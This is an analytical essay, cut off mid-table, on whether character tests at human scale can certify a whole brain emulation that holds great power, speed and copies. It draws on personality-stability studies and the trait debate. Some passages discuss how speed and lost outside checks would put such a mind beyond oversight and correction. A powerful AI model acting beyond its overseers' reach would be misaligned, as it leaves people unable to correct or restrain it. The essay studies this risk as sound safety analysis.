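# Whether character measured at human scale predicts conduct at vast power and speed

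## What a certificate of character would have to cover

A whole brain emulation would be a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the prospect for decades. They are interested partly because an operator could speed up, copy or edit an emulation in ways that are impossible with a body. Such a mind might come to hold a great deal of power, whether or not anyone planned it.

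Suppose somebody chooses a person with a good record, makes an emulation of that person, tries to improve its moral character further, and tests it before handing over any power. If the tests go well, they issue a certificate of character, which is a judgement, based on tests and records, that this mind deserves trust with certain stated powers. All the evidence for that judgement comes from human scale, meaning the range of power, speed, lifespan and outside checks within which people have lived so far. The emulation would use its powers outside that range, where it is far from obvious that the judgement still holds.

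### Emulation and the state of the science

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so many different minds could have written the same pages.

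An emulation needs both a scan of the brain and a working model of how the scanned parts behave, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats these as two largely separate problems. Both are progressing in small animals. Researchers have mapped every connection in a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, and in the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000. After the release of the male fly's map, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The map records how many connections run between two neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell.

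For humans the gap is much wider. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre. That is 0.00007% of the whole, and human checkers had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Size is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model on a Chinese supercomputer with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, as many as a human brain has. But the model does not copy any particular person's brain. They generated the wiring statistically from brain-imaging data, drew the strengths and delays of the connections from normal distributions, and left out plasticity, the changes in connections through which brains learn.

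Estimates of when a human brain could be emulated are rough. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a functional digital twin of the human brain twenty years away. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?* describes a full synaptic map of a human brain as far beyond what is now technically or economically feasible. The certificate therefore concerns a hypothetical mind, but much of the evidence that would go into it is about human beings and already exists.

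### A faithful copy and a good one

Certifying that an emulation is a faithful copy of a person would not establish whether it has good character. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as the degree of correspondence between a real person and the emulation made from that person's scan. They propose to measure it with a large battery of tests, from memory tasks and planning puzzles to the recall of private memories. The emulation should match the original person's results, even where those are poor, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. By the same reasoning, a perfect copy of a cruel person would be cruel and would still pass the tests.

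More accurate brain models would not close this gap. Zanichelli and colleagues rate the observable behaviour of brain models on several scales, and the highest ratings cover a complete personality profile, learning over years, and behaviour in situations unlike any in the reference data. A model with the top rating on every scale would act as the original person would have in strange circumstances, but nobody has seen how that person would act in them, and the person may not know either.

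Moral enhancement, the attempt to improve people's moral dispositions by technical means such as drugs, adds a further difficulty. With an emulation, an operator could intervene more directly by changing some parameters, running the altered mind through a set of dilemmas, comparing its choices with the earlier ones, and restoring a saved version if the result was worse. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, warns that moral dispositions are complex, and fragile when people intervene on them with technology. His opening example is a drug that makes people more disposed to co-operate but has unexpected consequences. Keeping a saved version protects only against side effects that the operator notices.

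Enhancement also weakens the evidence. If a copy is judged by its fidelity to the original, every successful improvement counts as an error. And the longest record, the decades that the original person lived, describes a mind that the enhancers have since changed. Small changes leave most of that record relevant, but deep ones might produce a much better mind about which there is hardly any record.

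Linssen and Koene think it reasonable to expect that uploading itself may shift someone's personality, needs, desires and goals, since they have left their biological body behind. They see a case for giving the first battery of tests straight after the upload, so that the scores reflect the new hardware and not later changes in how the person sees themselves. That timing seems right for checking fidelity, but it is close to the worst for checking character, because the certificate has to cover those later changes. Even for fidelity, they regard a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient.

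### Interpolation, extrapolation and the assumption between them

The tests of character would measure traits, or at least begin with them. A trait, such as patience or honesty, is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, which varies between people and which psychologists can score. Using a trait score to forecast conduct means extrapolating from observed situations to a new one, and how safe that is depends on where the new situation lies relative to the observed ones.

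If a girl is 102 centimetres tall at four and 115 at six, anyone can estimate that she was about 108 or 109 at five and be nearly right. This is interpolation, a guess between observed points. Extending the same straight line to age thirty, at 6.5 centimetres a year, would make her 2.71 metres tall. That prediction fails because growth slows and then stops, which two measurements from early childhood can't show, however accurate they are.

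Researchers in artificial intelligence constantly meet the same problem. They call it a distribution shift when the conditions in which a mind is used differ from those in which it was shaped or tested. Conditions outside the range covered by training or tests are out of distribution. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and may behave dangerously in an office. Mineault reports that, according to its maker, the virtual fly in the game Beat Saber was overtrained on one piece of music and does not generalise to others. Issawiki also lists a human counterpart, a person in a situation that nothing in their experience has taught them to handle.

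Extrapolating from tested conditions to untested ones requires an extra premise, here called a bridging assumption, and some bridging assumptions are excellent. Naval architects can test a hull by towing a small model because the waves a ship makes follow a known law, in which the matching speed grows with the square root of the length. A model at one twenty-fifth of the ship's length, towed at one fifth of its speed, makes the same pattern of waves in miniature. From this law, the architects know which features of the test have to match the real voyage and how to convert the rest. Friction needs a separate correction, which they also know how to make. For the girl's height, the bridging assumption was that growth continues at a constant rate, and it was false. There is no law for character like the one for waves, and we need evidence to judge whether the available assumptions are more like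 the one about height.

### What changes between the test and the use

At least six conditions would differ between an ordinary human life and the life of an emulation with great powers.

- Power over others. The emulation could affect far more people than anyone whose character psychologists have tested. It might also act on them more directly than a king or president can, since a ruler needs officials and soldiers who are willing to carry out orders.
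- Speed. On fast enough hardware the emulation would live through more time than the people around it.
- Copying. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that with speed and copying together, a single uploaded brain could turn into a vast population of very fast thinkers. The copies start out identical and drift apart as their experiences differ. No human being has had to decide what they owe to another instance of themselves, or has worked with a thousand colleagues who all share the same blind spots.
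- Length of life. With backups and no ageing body, it could go on long past any human age.
- Loss of equals. Most people live among others who are about as strong and as clever as they are, and who can argue back. An emulation far above everyone else would have only its copies for company at its own level.
- Loss of penalties and outside checks. Courts, elections and gossip work on the assumption that a wrongdoer has one body, which somebody can find, and that there is time to react.

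Speed is the easiest of these to quantify and perhaps the easiest to underestimate. Subjective time, the time the emulation experiences, equals calendar time multiplied by the emulation's speed relative to a living brain. At 1,000 times human speed, the conversion is as follows:

| Calendar time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|
| One hour | About six weeks |
| One day | About 2.7 years |
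| One week | About 19 years |
| One year | 1,000 years |

A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would live eighty subjective years in 29 days. An overseer who inspected it every Monday would see it about once every 19 subjective years. A five-second spoken warning would seem to it to last an hour and twenty-three minutes. A thousand copies running at this speed for one calendar year would live a million subjective years between them.

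The factor of 1,000 is only a round number. Linssen and Koene think that an emulation could run at almost any multiple of real time, given enough computing power. That is a large requirement, since even simplified models of mammalian brains strain today's hardware when they run in real time. A smaller factor would reduce the figures but not remove the problem, because an emulation running at ten times human speed would still experience a ten-year appointment as a century.

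The conditions would also change together. If each of the six is either changed or unchanged, there are 64 combinations. We see only one of these in ordinary life, and a programme that altered one condition at a time would add six more. The certificate has to cover the combination in which all six have changed, and there is no reason to expect their effects to simply add up. For example, the effect of a very long life could depend on whether the person lives among equals who can argue back.

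### The ring of Gyges

The oldest well-known form of the question is in the second book of Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of an ancestor of Gyges, a shepherd who served the king of Lydia. The shepherd finds a gold ring on a corpse in a chasm that an earthquake has opened. When he turns the setting of the ring inwards, he becomes invisible. He arranges to be sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and predicts that the two men would behave alike. On this view, people are just because they cannot get away with injustice.

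The ring isolates one of the six changes, the loss of detection and therefore of penalties. The shepherd keeps one body and an ordinary lifespan, and he thinks no faster than before. He gains power over others only at the end, through what he did with the ring, and he still lives among people who are his equals in most respects. Even the change he does face is familiar on a small scale, since everyone has at some time been alone with something worth stealing. So the story considerably understates what the emulation would face. Somebody who would misuse the ring is a poor candidate for greater powers, but resisting it is only the most familiar part of the test.

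Socrates answers Glaucon that justice is a kind of order in the soul, and that a person whose soul is in order has reason to act justly with or without the ring. This is a strong bridging assumption, because it means that the right character fixes conduct in all conditions. Even if it is true, the testers still have to find out who has such a soul. Glaucon had already shown why this is difficult when he described an unjust man so skilled that he has a perfect reputation for justice.

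### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the central argument runs as follows.

1. All the good conduct in the record, test results included, took place at human scale.
2. Conduct depends on character and on conditions.
3. The conditions under which the emulation would use its powers lie outside the range that the record covers.
4. Two characters can therefore agree everywhere in the record and still differ in the new conditions, so the record alone does not fix what the emulation would do there.
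5. A certificate that reaches the new conditions therefore needs a bridging assumption, and can be no better supported than that assumption is.

For the fourth step, write conduct as a function f(c, x), where c is character and x stands for the conditions. The record gives values of f(c, x) for many conditions x, all inside the human range H, but the certificate concerns f(c, x\*), where x\* lies outside H. Suppose one treasurer is honest because she cares about the people whose money she looks after, and another is honest because auditors would catch her. Their accounts look the same as long as the auditors keep coming, so more years of clean accounts would not tell the two apart. To distinguish them, somebody has to vary the conditions or find evidence about character that does not come from conduct.

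The argument does not show that the emulation would behave badly. Freedom from fear and want might make some people kinder. The argument also applies beyond emulations. A bank that promotes a cashier to manager relies on a bridging assumption too, but it has seen thousands of cashiers become managers and can check how well their conduct as cashiers predicted their conduct as managers.

One objection to the first and third premises is that the human record already includes absolute rulers, people who outlived all their rivals, and people beyond the reach of any court. This is a fair point about power and checks, and it makes the evidence on powerful people worth close study, but it doesn't help with speed or copying, for which there are no human cases. Another reply is to try to make the third premise false by including the new conditions in the test, and the researcher Carl Shulman has proposed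 ways of testing copies along these lines. A third is that some dispositions depend very little on conditions, so the second premise, though true, matters less than it seems to. This is an empirical claim about human beings, and it could be right about some traits and wrong about others.

### Are humans safe only within a narrow range?

The argument so far leaves open how quickly conduct goes wrong outside the tested range, if it does. The computer engineer Wei Dai suspects it could happen quickly. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, he notes that machine-learning systems tend to have trouble with distribution shifts, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be exempt. He worries that well-meaning AI systems could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. Their values might then no longer apply, or might give essentially random answers.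 He also worries about arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. In a remark quoted by Issawiki, he compares a human being to a badly designed AI whose only claim to safety is that it did well when tested on "a very narrow distribution of inputs".

Dai's worry in these passages also applies to certifying emulations, though he was not writing about that. An emulation that received vast powers on a fixed date would have had no time to adjust to them gradually. It would also have a great deal of subjective time and few equals to object to its reasoning, so it could reach odd conclusions through persuasive but wrong arguments of its own.

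Nobody has settled how narrow the range is. Humans evolved in small groups and now live in cities of millions, with laws and technologies their ancestors could not have imagined, and most behave tolerably well most of the time. Some human values evidently survive a large shift. But that shift took thousands of years, customs and institutions changed along with it, and people who went badly wrong usually had neighbours strong enough to stop them. It is evidence that humanity as a whole can adapt slowly. A single mind that has to adapt within a year, with nobody able to restrain it, is a harder case.

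Defenders of emulation can reasonably reply that human values are at least a known starting point. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people hope for AI systems whose architecture mirrors the human brain, because this might make machine behaviour easier to align with human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions but does not examine the idea that emulations could serve as a "ground-truth" for those values. A faithful emulation would begin with attachments and scruples that other people recognise. Its likely failings, such as vanity and favouritism, would also be familiar, so testers would know roughly what to look for, which they might not with a mind built from scratch.

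This is a good reason to prefer an emulation to an alien mind of equal power, if those are the only choices. It is weaker support for a certificate, because it concerns only how the mind starts out, and a certificate has to cover what the mind will be like after a long time in conditions that nobody has lived through. The strength of the reply depends on how much people change and whether they change in predictable directions. Dai has asked for empirical evidence on how much of a problem human safety is. Some relevant evidence comes from studies that measured the same people's traits at two times, sometimes decades apart.

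## How stable personality is, and over what span of time

Psychologists usually express the stability of a trait as a retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's scores on that trait at two times. For adults these correlations are high by the standards of psychology, and anyone certifying someone's character would want to rely on them. How much they can support such a judgment depends on what they measure and on how well they hold beyond the few decades that anyone has studied.

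### What a retest correlation measures

Suppose a group of people take the same test twice. Person i scores xᵢ the first time and yᵢ the second, and the group averages are x̄ and ȳ. The retest correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The formula for r uses only each score's distance from the group's average on that occasion. If everybody loses thirty points, the average also drops by thirty, so the distances and r stay the same. r therefore measures rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their positions relative to one another, although the name is slightly loose because r also depends on the gaps between people. It does not measure mean-level change, which is a rise or fall in the group's average score, or any one person's absolute level.

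The table gives five imaginary people's scores on an honesty test with a pass mark of 65, and two things that might happen to them later.

| Person | First test | Later: everyone 30 points worse | Later: order reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Ben | 85 | 55 | 90 |
| Chloe | 80 | 50 | 85 |
| David | 75 | 45 | 80 |
| Ema | 70 | 40 | 75 |
| Average | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Number who pass | 5 | 0 | 5 |
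| Correlation with first test | | 1 | 0 |

If everyone becomes worse by the same amount, all five fail even though the correlation is 1. All five still pass if their order is random but the average holds, and the correlation is then 0. A pass mark depends on absolute levels, so a retest correlation cannot support one unless we also know how the average has changed. That would be hard to find out for an emulation, since a single mind living under new conditions has no group of peers whose average anyone could track.

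Changes in a group's average and changes in its rank order are distinct in real data as well. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, the average agreeableness of 244 students rose clearly over six years, by 0.72 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). The retest correlation for the same trait was .50, which means the students' rank order also changed a good deal.

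Much of the average change in human personality is welcome. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), a meta-analysis of 92 samples, found that people grew more conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between 20 and 40, while agreeableness changed only in old age. Psychologists call this the maturity principle. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) explains maturity as becoming better at handling social relationships and challenges. If people mature because partners, colleagues and neighbours reward them for it, an emulation without equals might lack what drives the change. Social dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-confidence, also rises in young adulthood, which is harmless in most people but less obviously so in a mind with vast powers.

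Individuals can also move against the average trend. Damian and colleagues compared 1,795 Americans' descriptions of themselves at about 16 and fifty years later, and counted how many had changed by more than measurement error would explain. On a typical trait, about 40% had. On the mature personality scale, which covers working efficiently and accepting responsibility, 58.7% had risen and only about 2% had fallen, which is no more than chance would produce. This is good evidence that real decline in responsibility is rare over an ordinary life. But teenagers have a lot of room to rise, and a certificate would start from an adult chosen for already being unusually good, who has less.

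### Years and decades

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, pooled 3,217 retest correlations from 152 studies. With the interval between tests held at 6.7 years, the average correlation was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70.

If scores follow the usual bell curve, the best forecast of a person's later distance from the average is their current distance times the correlation between the two tests. With a correlation of .74, someone two standard deviations above average, in roughly the top 2%, should be about 1.5 above it seven years later, give or take two-thirds of a standard deviation. Part of that drop isn't a real change in the person, because people with extreme scores have often had some luck on the day. A person picked for emulation because of an outstanding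 score will therefore probably score closer to the average next time.

More recent data put the plateau earlier in life. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis by Bleidorn and colleagues, used only studies published after the start of 2005. Its analysis of rank-order stability covered 189 samples and 178,503 people. It found that stability increases through early life and levels off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further increase after 25.

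Researchers dispute whether stability falls again in old age. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, examined two national panels, each with four rounds of personality tests, over intervals of 4, 8 and 12 years. Among 15,465 Australians, stability clearly declined past the age of 50. Among 21,777 Germans the pattern was more mixed, but on the whole it pointed the same way. Changes in health accounted for the decline, and Seifert and colleagues warn that analysts who drop everyone with missing later scores will underestimate the decline or miss it. An emulation with no ageing body might escape this kind of instability. The warning still matters to anyone who uses the human data, because people who stay in a long study tend to be healthier and steadier than those who leave.

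Some of the instability in all these figures comes from the tests themselves. In *Personality stability and change across the academic semester* (2025), students took the same questionnaires twice within one term, and the lowest correlation between the two sets of scores for any trait was .54. Few people's characters change that much in a few months. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack complains on his blog, Replication Index, that textbooks and reviews often quote such raw correlations as if they measured stability. After correcting for measurement error, he puts the stability of adult traits at about .98 over one year and .82 over ten.

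Measured stability is lower over half a century or more. In the American sample, Damian and colleagues found an average rank-order stability of .23, or .31 after correction. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, by Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), covered 63 years, the longest span they knew of. Scottish teachers had rated 1,208 pupils on six characteristics in about 1950. At 77, 174 of the survivors rated themselves on the same six and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the simple correlations showed significant stability. A model that allowed for the habits of different raters gave estimates of .26 for the trait "stability of moods" and .22 for conscientiousness, the latter just short of statistical significance.

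The Scottish result is weak evidence of real change, since a teacher judging a pupil and a pensioner judging himself may disagree even if the pupil has not changed. Both studies also began in adolescence, when traits are still settling. Studies that start in middle age find higher correlations. Harris and colleagues describe one in which 99 men retook a personality inventory after thirty years, and the correlations on its scales ranged from .28 to .74. But in another study, which tested Harvard alumni at about 22 and again at 67, the three reported traits correlated at only .19 to .38.

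### How far the evidence covers honesty

Nearly all this research sorts traits into the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). The Big Five does not include honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and freedom from greed, and is perhaps the trait most relevant to the purpose of a certificate. Honesty-humility belongs to a rival six-trait scheme called HEXACO.

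*Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014), a meta-analysis of studies of twins and other siblings, used the Big Five categories, so any measure of honesty in the original studies would have ended up under another heading. Agreeableness, one of the nearest substitutes, is also among the less studied traits, with 43 sets of results against 98 for extraversion. Of the 330 sets in total, 253 came from people describing themselves, a method that suits sociability better than honesty because a dishonest person can claim to be honest.

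A defender of the certificate could answer that the gap hardly matters, because Briley and Tucker-Drob found the differences in stability among the Big Five "strikingly trivial", with agreeableness only slightly less stable than average. Over a few years, it therefore seems reasonable to assume that honesty is about as stable as the other traits, although Bleidorn and colleagues found narrow traits less stable than broad ones. The assumption is shakier over fifty years. In the American sample, the corrected figures ranged from .13 for impulsiveness to .43 for mature personality, with social sensitivity, the tendency to put oneself in another's place, at .35.

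### Where the stability comes from

An emulation would leave behind most of the surroundings in which the original person's character had held steady, so it matters whether stability comes from the person or from the surroundings. Briley and Tucker-Drob approached this question with 24 studies of 21,057 pairs of siblings, mostly by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's score today predicts the other twin's score years later, and does so better for identical pairs, then genes are helping to hold the trait in place. The method splits the retest correlation into two parts:

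r = a₁ · r_A · a₂ + e₁ · r_E · e₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of genetic influences at the two times, and r_A is how much those influences overlap. The e terms are the equivalent measures for the environment, which in these studies means every non-genetic cause of differences between siblings.

The genetic part of stability was about .36 throughout life, over intervals of roughly five and a half years. It stays flat because genetic influences become more stable until about 30 but account for a shrinking share of the differences between people, from nearly 70% around birth to roughly 40% in adulthood. (*The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality* (2025) puts the share for a general personality factor at about half, at every wave from adolescence into young adulthood.) The environmental part grows from almost nothing in early childhood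 to .17 at age 15, .25 at 30 and .31 at 60, and so accounts for nearly all of the rise in stability with age.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether life experience shapes basic traits. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, the main proponents of the five-factor theory, hold that it does not. They compare personality to height, which follows a largely inborn course if a child has enough to eat. Brent Roberts and others reply that personality grows more stable with age because people settle into jobs, marriages and circles of friends. On McCrae and Costa's view, moving someone into radically new surroundings should change their traits little, while on Roberts's view it removes one of the things that kept them stable. The twin data favour Roberts on why stability rises with age.

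As a rough illustration, the expected correlation for a person of 60 over the next five or six years is about .36 + .31 = .67. If replacing the environment wiped out the environmental part and left the genetic part untouched, the correlation would fall to .36. The drop would probably be smaller at first, because much of the effect of past surroundings is stored in the brain as habits, memories and loyalties, which a faithful emulation would keep. It could eventually be larger, because genes steady a trait partly by leading people to seek out certain kinds of company and work. The twin method counts that effect as genetic even though it depends on the company and work being there.

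Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, used data on Swedish twins to test whether choosing surroundings that suit their traits makes people more extreme or merely keeps them as they are. For neuroticism, extraversion and openness, the second explanation fit the data better. A powerful emulation would have far more freedom to choose its surroundings than the twins did, which might make its personality even more stable.

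People's personalities stay stable partly because of how others react to them. A warm person puts others at ease, they are friendly in return, and their friendliness keeps the person warm. A fast emulation would wait many subjective hours for each friendly reply from a human. Its copies would share its tendencies, so they might reinforce the bad ones as well as the good.

### A thousand subjective years

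The simplest way to extend the data is to assume that traits keep changing at a constant rate and that everything that shapes them can eventually change. Correlations over successive periods then multiply, so if s is the stability over one year, the correlation after t years is sᵗ. In 1984 James Conley estimated s at .98 after correcting for measurement error. Roberts and DelVecchio's average raw correlations, .55 over one year and .25 over forty, give the same number. Measurement error should lower both by about the same proportion, so it cancels in their ratio, .25/.55 = .45. That ratio covers the 39 years between the two intervals, and the 39th root of .45 is .98.

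At that rate, the correlation is .82 after 10 years, .45 after 40, .13 after 100 and about two billionths after 1,000. It halves every 34 years, or every twelve and a half days for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

Slightly higher estimates of s still imply almost no correlation over a millennium. In another post on Replication Index, Schimmack used an American survey that tested people three times over about twenty years. He estimated corrected 20-year stabilities ranging from .83 for neuroticism to .92 for extraversion and conscientiousness, with agreeableness at .88. If that rate continued, agreeableness would still correlate with its starting level at .53 after a century, much higher than Conley's rate implies, but at only .002 after a millennium.

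Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, questioned the assumption that everything can change. Their model combines chance events, the mutual influence of people and their surroundings, and a constant factor that never changes and keeps pulling a person back towards the same point. Without the constant, the correlation sinks to zero. With it, the curve falls for a while and then levels off. In a simplified form, if c is the permanent share of the differences between people,

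r(t) = c + (1 − c) · sᵗ

The next table compares Conley's curve with two that level off, one at .20 and one at .50. Their yearly rates of change, s = .973 and s = .9555, are chosen so that all three curves nearly match over the first ten years.

| Subjective time | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed | Decay to zero | Levels off at .20 | Levels off at .50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 hours | .98 | .98 | .98 |
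| 10 years | 3.7 days | .82 | .81 | .82 |
| 20 years | 7.3 days | .67 | .66 | .70 |
| 40 years | 14.6 days | .45 | .47 | .58 |
| 100 years | 5 weeks | .13 | .25 | .51 |
| 1,000 years | 1 year | .00 | .20 | .50 |

The curve that falls to zero and the curve that levels off at .20 stay within about .02 of each other for forty years. To tell them apart at forty years, researchers would need to retest about 5,000 people, and more after allowing for uncertainty in the correction for measurement error. A plateau at .50 would be easier to detect, but only in studies that run for several decades with comparable tests, and few such studies exist.

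The person who starts two standard deviations above average has about a 0.2% chance of being below average after ten years on any of the three curves. After 1,000 years the chance is 50% if the correlation decays to zero, 34% if it levels off at .20 and 12% if it levels off at .50. These percentages assume that the average itself doesn't change, which nobody can guarantee, and falling below the human average is far from becoming dangerous. The choice of curve hardly matters for a ten-year certificate, but a 1,000-year certificate depends almost entirely on which curve is right.

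Conley's rate and Fraley and Roberts's model both predicted the fifty-year American results reasonably well, so those results don't settle which is better. Conley's rate implies a corrected correlation of .36 after fifty years, and Damian and colleagues found .31. For people first tested in adolescence, Fraley and Roberts's model, which was fitted to much shorter studies, implied a plateau of about .20 before correction, and Damian and colleagues found .23.

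Three or more rounds of testing give better evidence of whether something lasting keeps people's scores correlated. If the correlation simply decayed with time, the correlation across the whole period should equal the product of the correlations across its parts. Schimmack applied this check to a study that had tested people at the start of college, at the end of it and at 40. The correlations across the two parts were .68 and .62, which multiply to .42, but the correlation across the whole period was .55. The higher figure suggests that something lasting contributes to the correlation.

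It is much less clear how much of personality is permanent. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, attributed 83% of the reliable differences in personality to stable influences. If that share were permanent, the same outstanding person would have only about one chance in 700 of being below average after a millennium. Replication Index's *open soep no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) puts the share from the same analysis at about 70%, and adds that few studies have the four rounds needed to separate permanent differences from slowly changing ones. In the twenty-year American survey, correlations were lower over twenty years than over ten, which is also evidence against their levelling off early at a high value.

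Even a firmly established plateau would leave open where the constant comes from. Genes are an obvious candidate, but Fraley and Roberts point out that placing the constant in the environment produces the same curves. A person may keep returning to the same level of honesty because the same family, profession and courts are always there. In that case the plateau would disappear along with them, and the human data would have given no warning. (An operator could create an artificial constant by resetting the emulation to a saved state at intervals, which is a safeguard and not a fact about character.)

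Subjective years may also not be the right unit. In human lives, a year of experience always comes with a year of bodily ageing and a year of events in the world, so retest studies can't separate their effects on personality. In an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human, the three would no longer coincide. Bereavements, lost jobs and other outside shocks would still arrive at calendar pace, so the emulation would go through a thousandth as many per subjective year. If those shocks cause most personality change, it might drift much more slowly than the table implies. But between shocks it would spend centuries alone with its own thoughts and its copies, and nobody has measured how much a mind changes under those conditions.

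## Whether trait scores predict conduct in unprecedented situations

Even if an emulation's trait scores stayed the same for a thousand subjective years, they would help its testers work out what it would do with its new powers only if such scores predict conduct. Psychologists have argued for most of a century about how well they do. The argument has lasted so long partly because the two sides often had different kinds of prediction in mind.

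An honesty score might predict how honestly someone behaves on average across hundreds of ordinary occasions, a single act, such as whether they return the extra change a cashier gives them tomorrow, or what they will do in a kind of situation they have never faced. The evidence is strong for averages, modest for single acts, and weakest for new kinds of situation. A certificate of character depends on this last kind of prediction.

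### Cheating, lying and stealing at school

*Studies in Deceit* (1928), by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, reported the first large study of honest behaviour. According to Fairchild (2006), 10,865 American pupils spent an average of four hours each on the tests. The researchers gave the children chances to cheat in class, at home, in athletic contests and in party games, to take money or small articles, and to lie about what they had done. In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions and the researchers secretly copied the papers. The next day they returned the originals with an answer key, asked the pupils to mark their own work, and treated any improved answer as evidence of cheating.

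Children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another, and correlations between tests of deceit averaged only about .23. May concluded that habits are specific and transfer "only to situations that have elements in common". This modest assumption about transfer gives little reason to expect trait scores to predict conduct at vast power and speed, because governing strangers at a thousand times their speed has few elements in common with marking one's own spelling test.

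One of Hartshorne and May's rules for an acceptable test was that it should not put a child under more moral strain than ordinary life does. The study therefore stayed within the range of everyday temptation by design. Ethics boards hold researchers to similar limits today.

### The .30 ceiling and the reply from averaging

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that behaviour is too inconsistent for broad traits to describe people accurately. Correlations between trait scores and behaviour, or between a person's behaviour in two different situations, seldom exceeded .30. Richard Nisbett later put the upper limit at .40. The view that situations matter far more than personality became known as situationism, and the dispute over it became known as the person-situation debate.

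David Funder, who took part in the debate, replies in W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* that a correlation of .40 is not small. If a test sorts people into two equal groups and half of all people behave well, forecasts at that correlation are right 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If scores and conduct both follow bell curves and the forecast is only "above average" or "below average", the figure is 63%. Situations predict conduct no better than traits do. When Funder and Daniel Ozer expressed the results of some classic experiments as correlations, being in a hurry affected helping at .39, the number of bystanders affected it at .38, and the victim's isolation affected obedience at .42. A later review put the typical effect of a situation in such experiments at .21.

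This is a good answer to the claim that personality hardly matters. It gives less support for certifying someone's character, because a forecast that is wrong three times in ten is no safer to rely on just because the alternatives are wrong as often.

Seymour Epstein's reply, in 1979, was that Mischel's critics and supporters alike had been looking at single acts. What someone does on one occasion depends partly on mood, luck and passing circumstances, and these tend to cancel out over many occasions. If two single occasions correlate at r, the averages of two sets of k occasions should correlate at

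r_k = k · r / [1 + (k − 1) · r]

If single honesty tests correlate at .23 on average, as Hartshorne and May found, two sets of nine tests would correlate at .73, and two sets of thirty at .90. By this calculation, the schoolchildren did differ reliably in honesty, but any one test was too short to show it.

In 2001 William Fleeson built on the same observation to propose that a trait is a distribution of momentary behaviour, with a centre and a spread. Researchers can measure the distribution by asking people several times a day how they have acted in the last half hour. *How Stable, Really?* summarises the results Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher obtained this way. People's trait scores predicted their average behaviour, but behaviour varied more within a person than between people, and "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". In *Moving Personality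 Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), Fleeson concluded that the situationists had been right about behaviour at a given moment and their opponents about behaviour over the long run.

On this view, an honest person's distribution sits high but still has a lower tail of dishonest acts. Most employers can tolerate these lapses because they care about average conduct and can repair the occasional damage. A lapse by an emulation with great powers might cause irreparable harm. If the emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed and made one major decision per subjective day, it would make 365,000 in a calendar year. If each decision independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being disastrous, the emulation would have a 97% chance of making at least one disastrous decision that year.

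### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging removes the luck of the occasion. It doesn't remove differences in how a person responds to one kind of situation and another, and those are the differences that matter for a new kind. The distinction is easier to see with the parts written out:

conduct = μₖ + p + qₖ + e

Here μₖ is how the average person behaves in situations of kind k, and p is how much better or worse than average this person behaves in general. The term qₖ is how far this person departs from their own general level in situations of that kind, as when someone is honest about money but not about their own mistakes. The last term, e, covers mood and chance on the particular occasion.

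Suppose p accounts for 20% of the differences in single acts among people in the same kind of situation, q for another 20% and e for the remaining 60%. These shares are invented, but they produce correlations about the size of those that started the debate.

| Forecast | Correlation |
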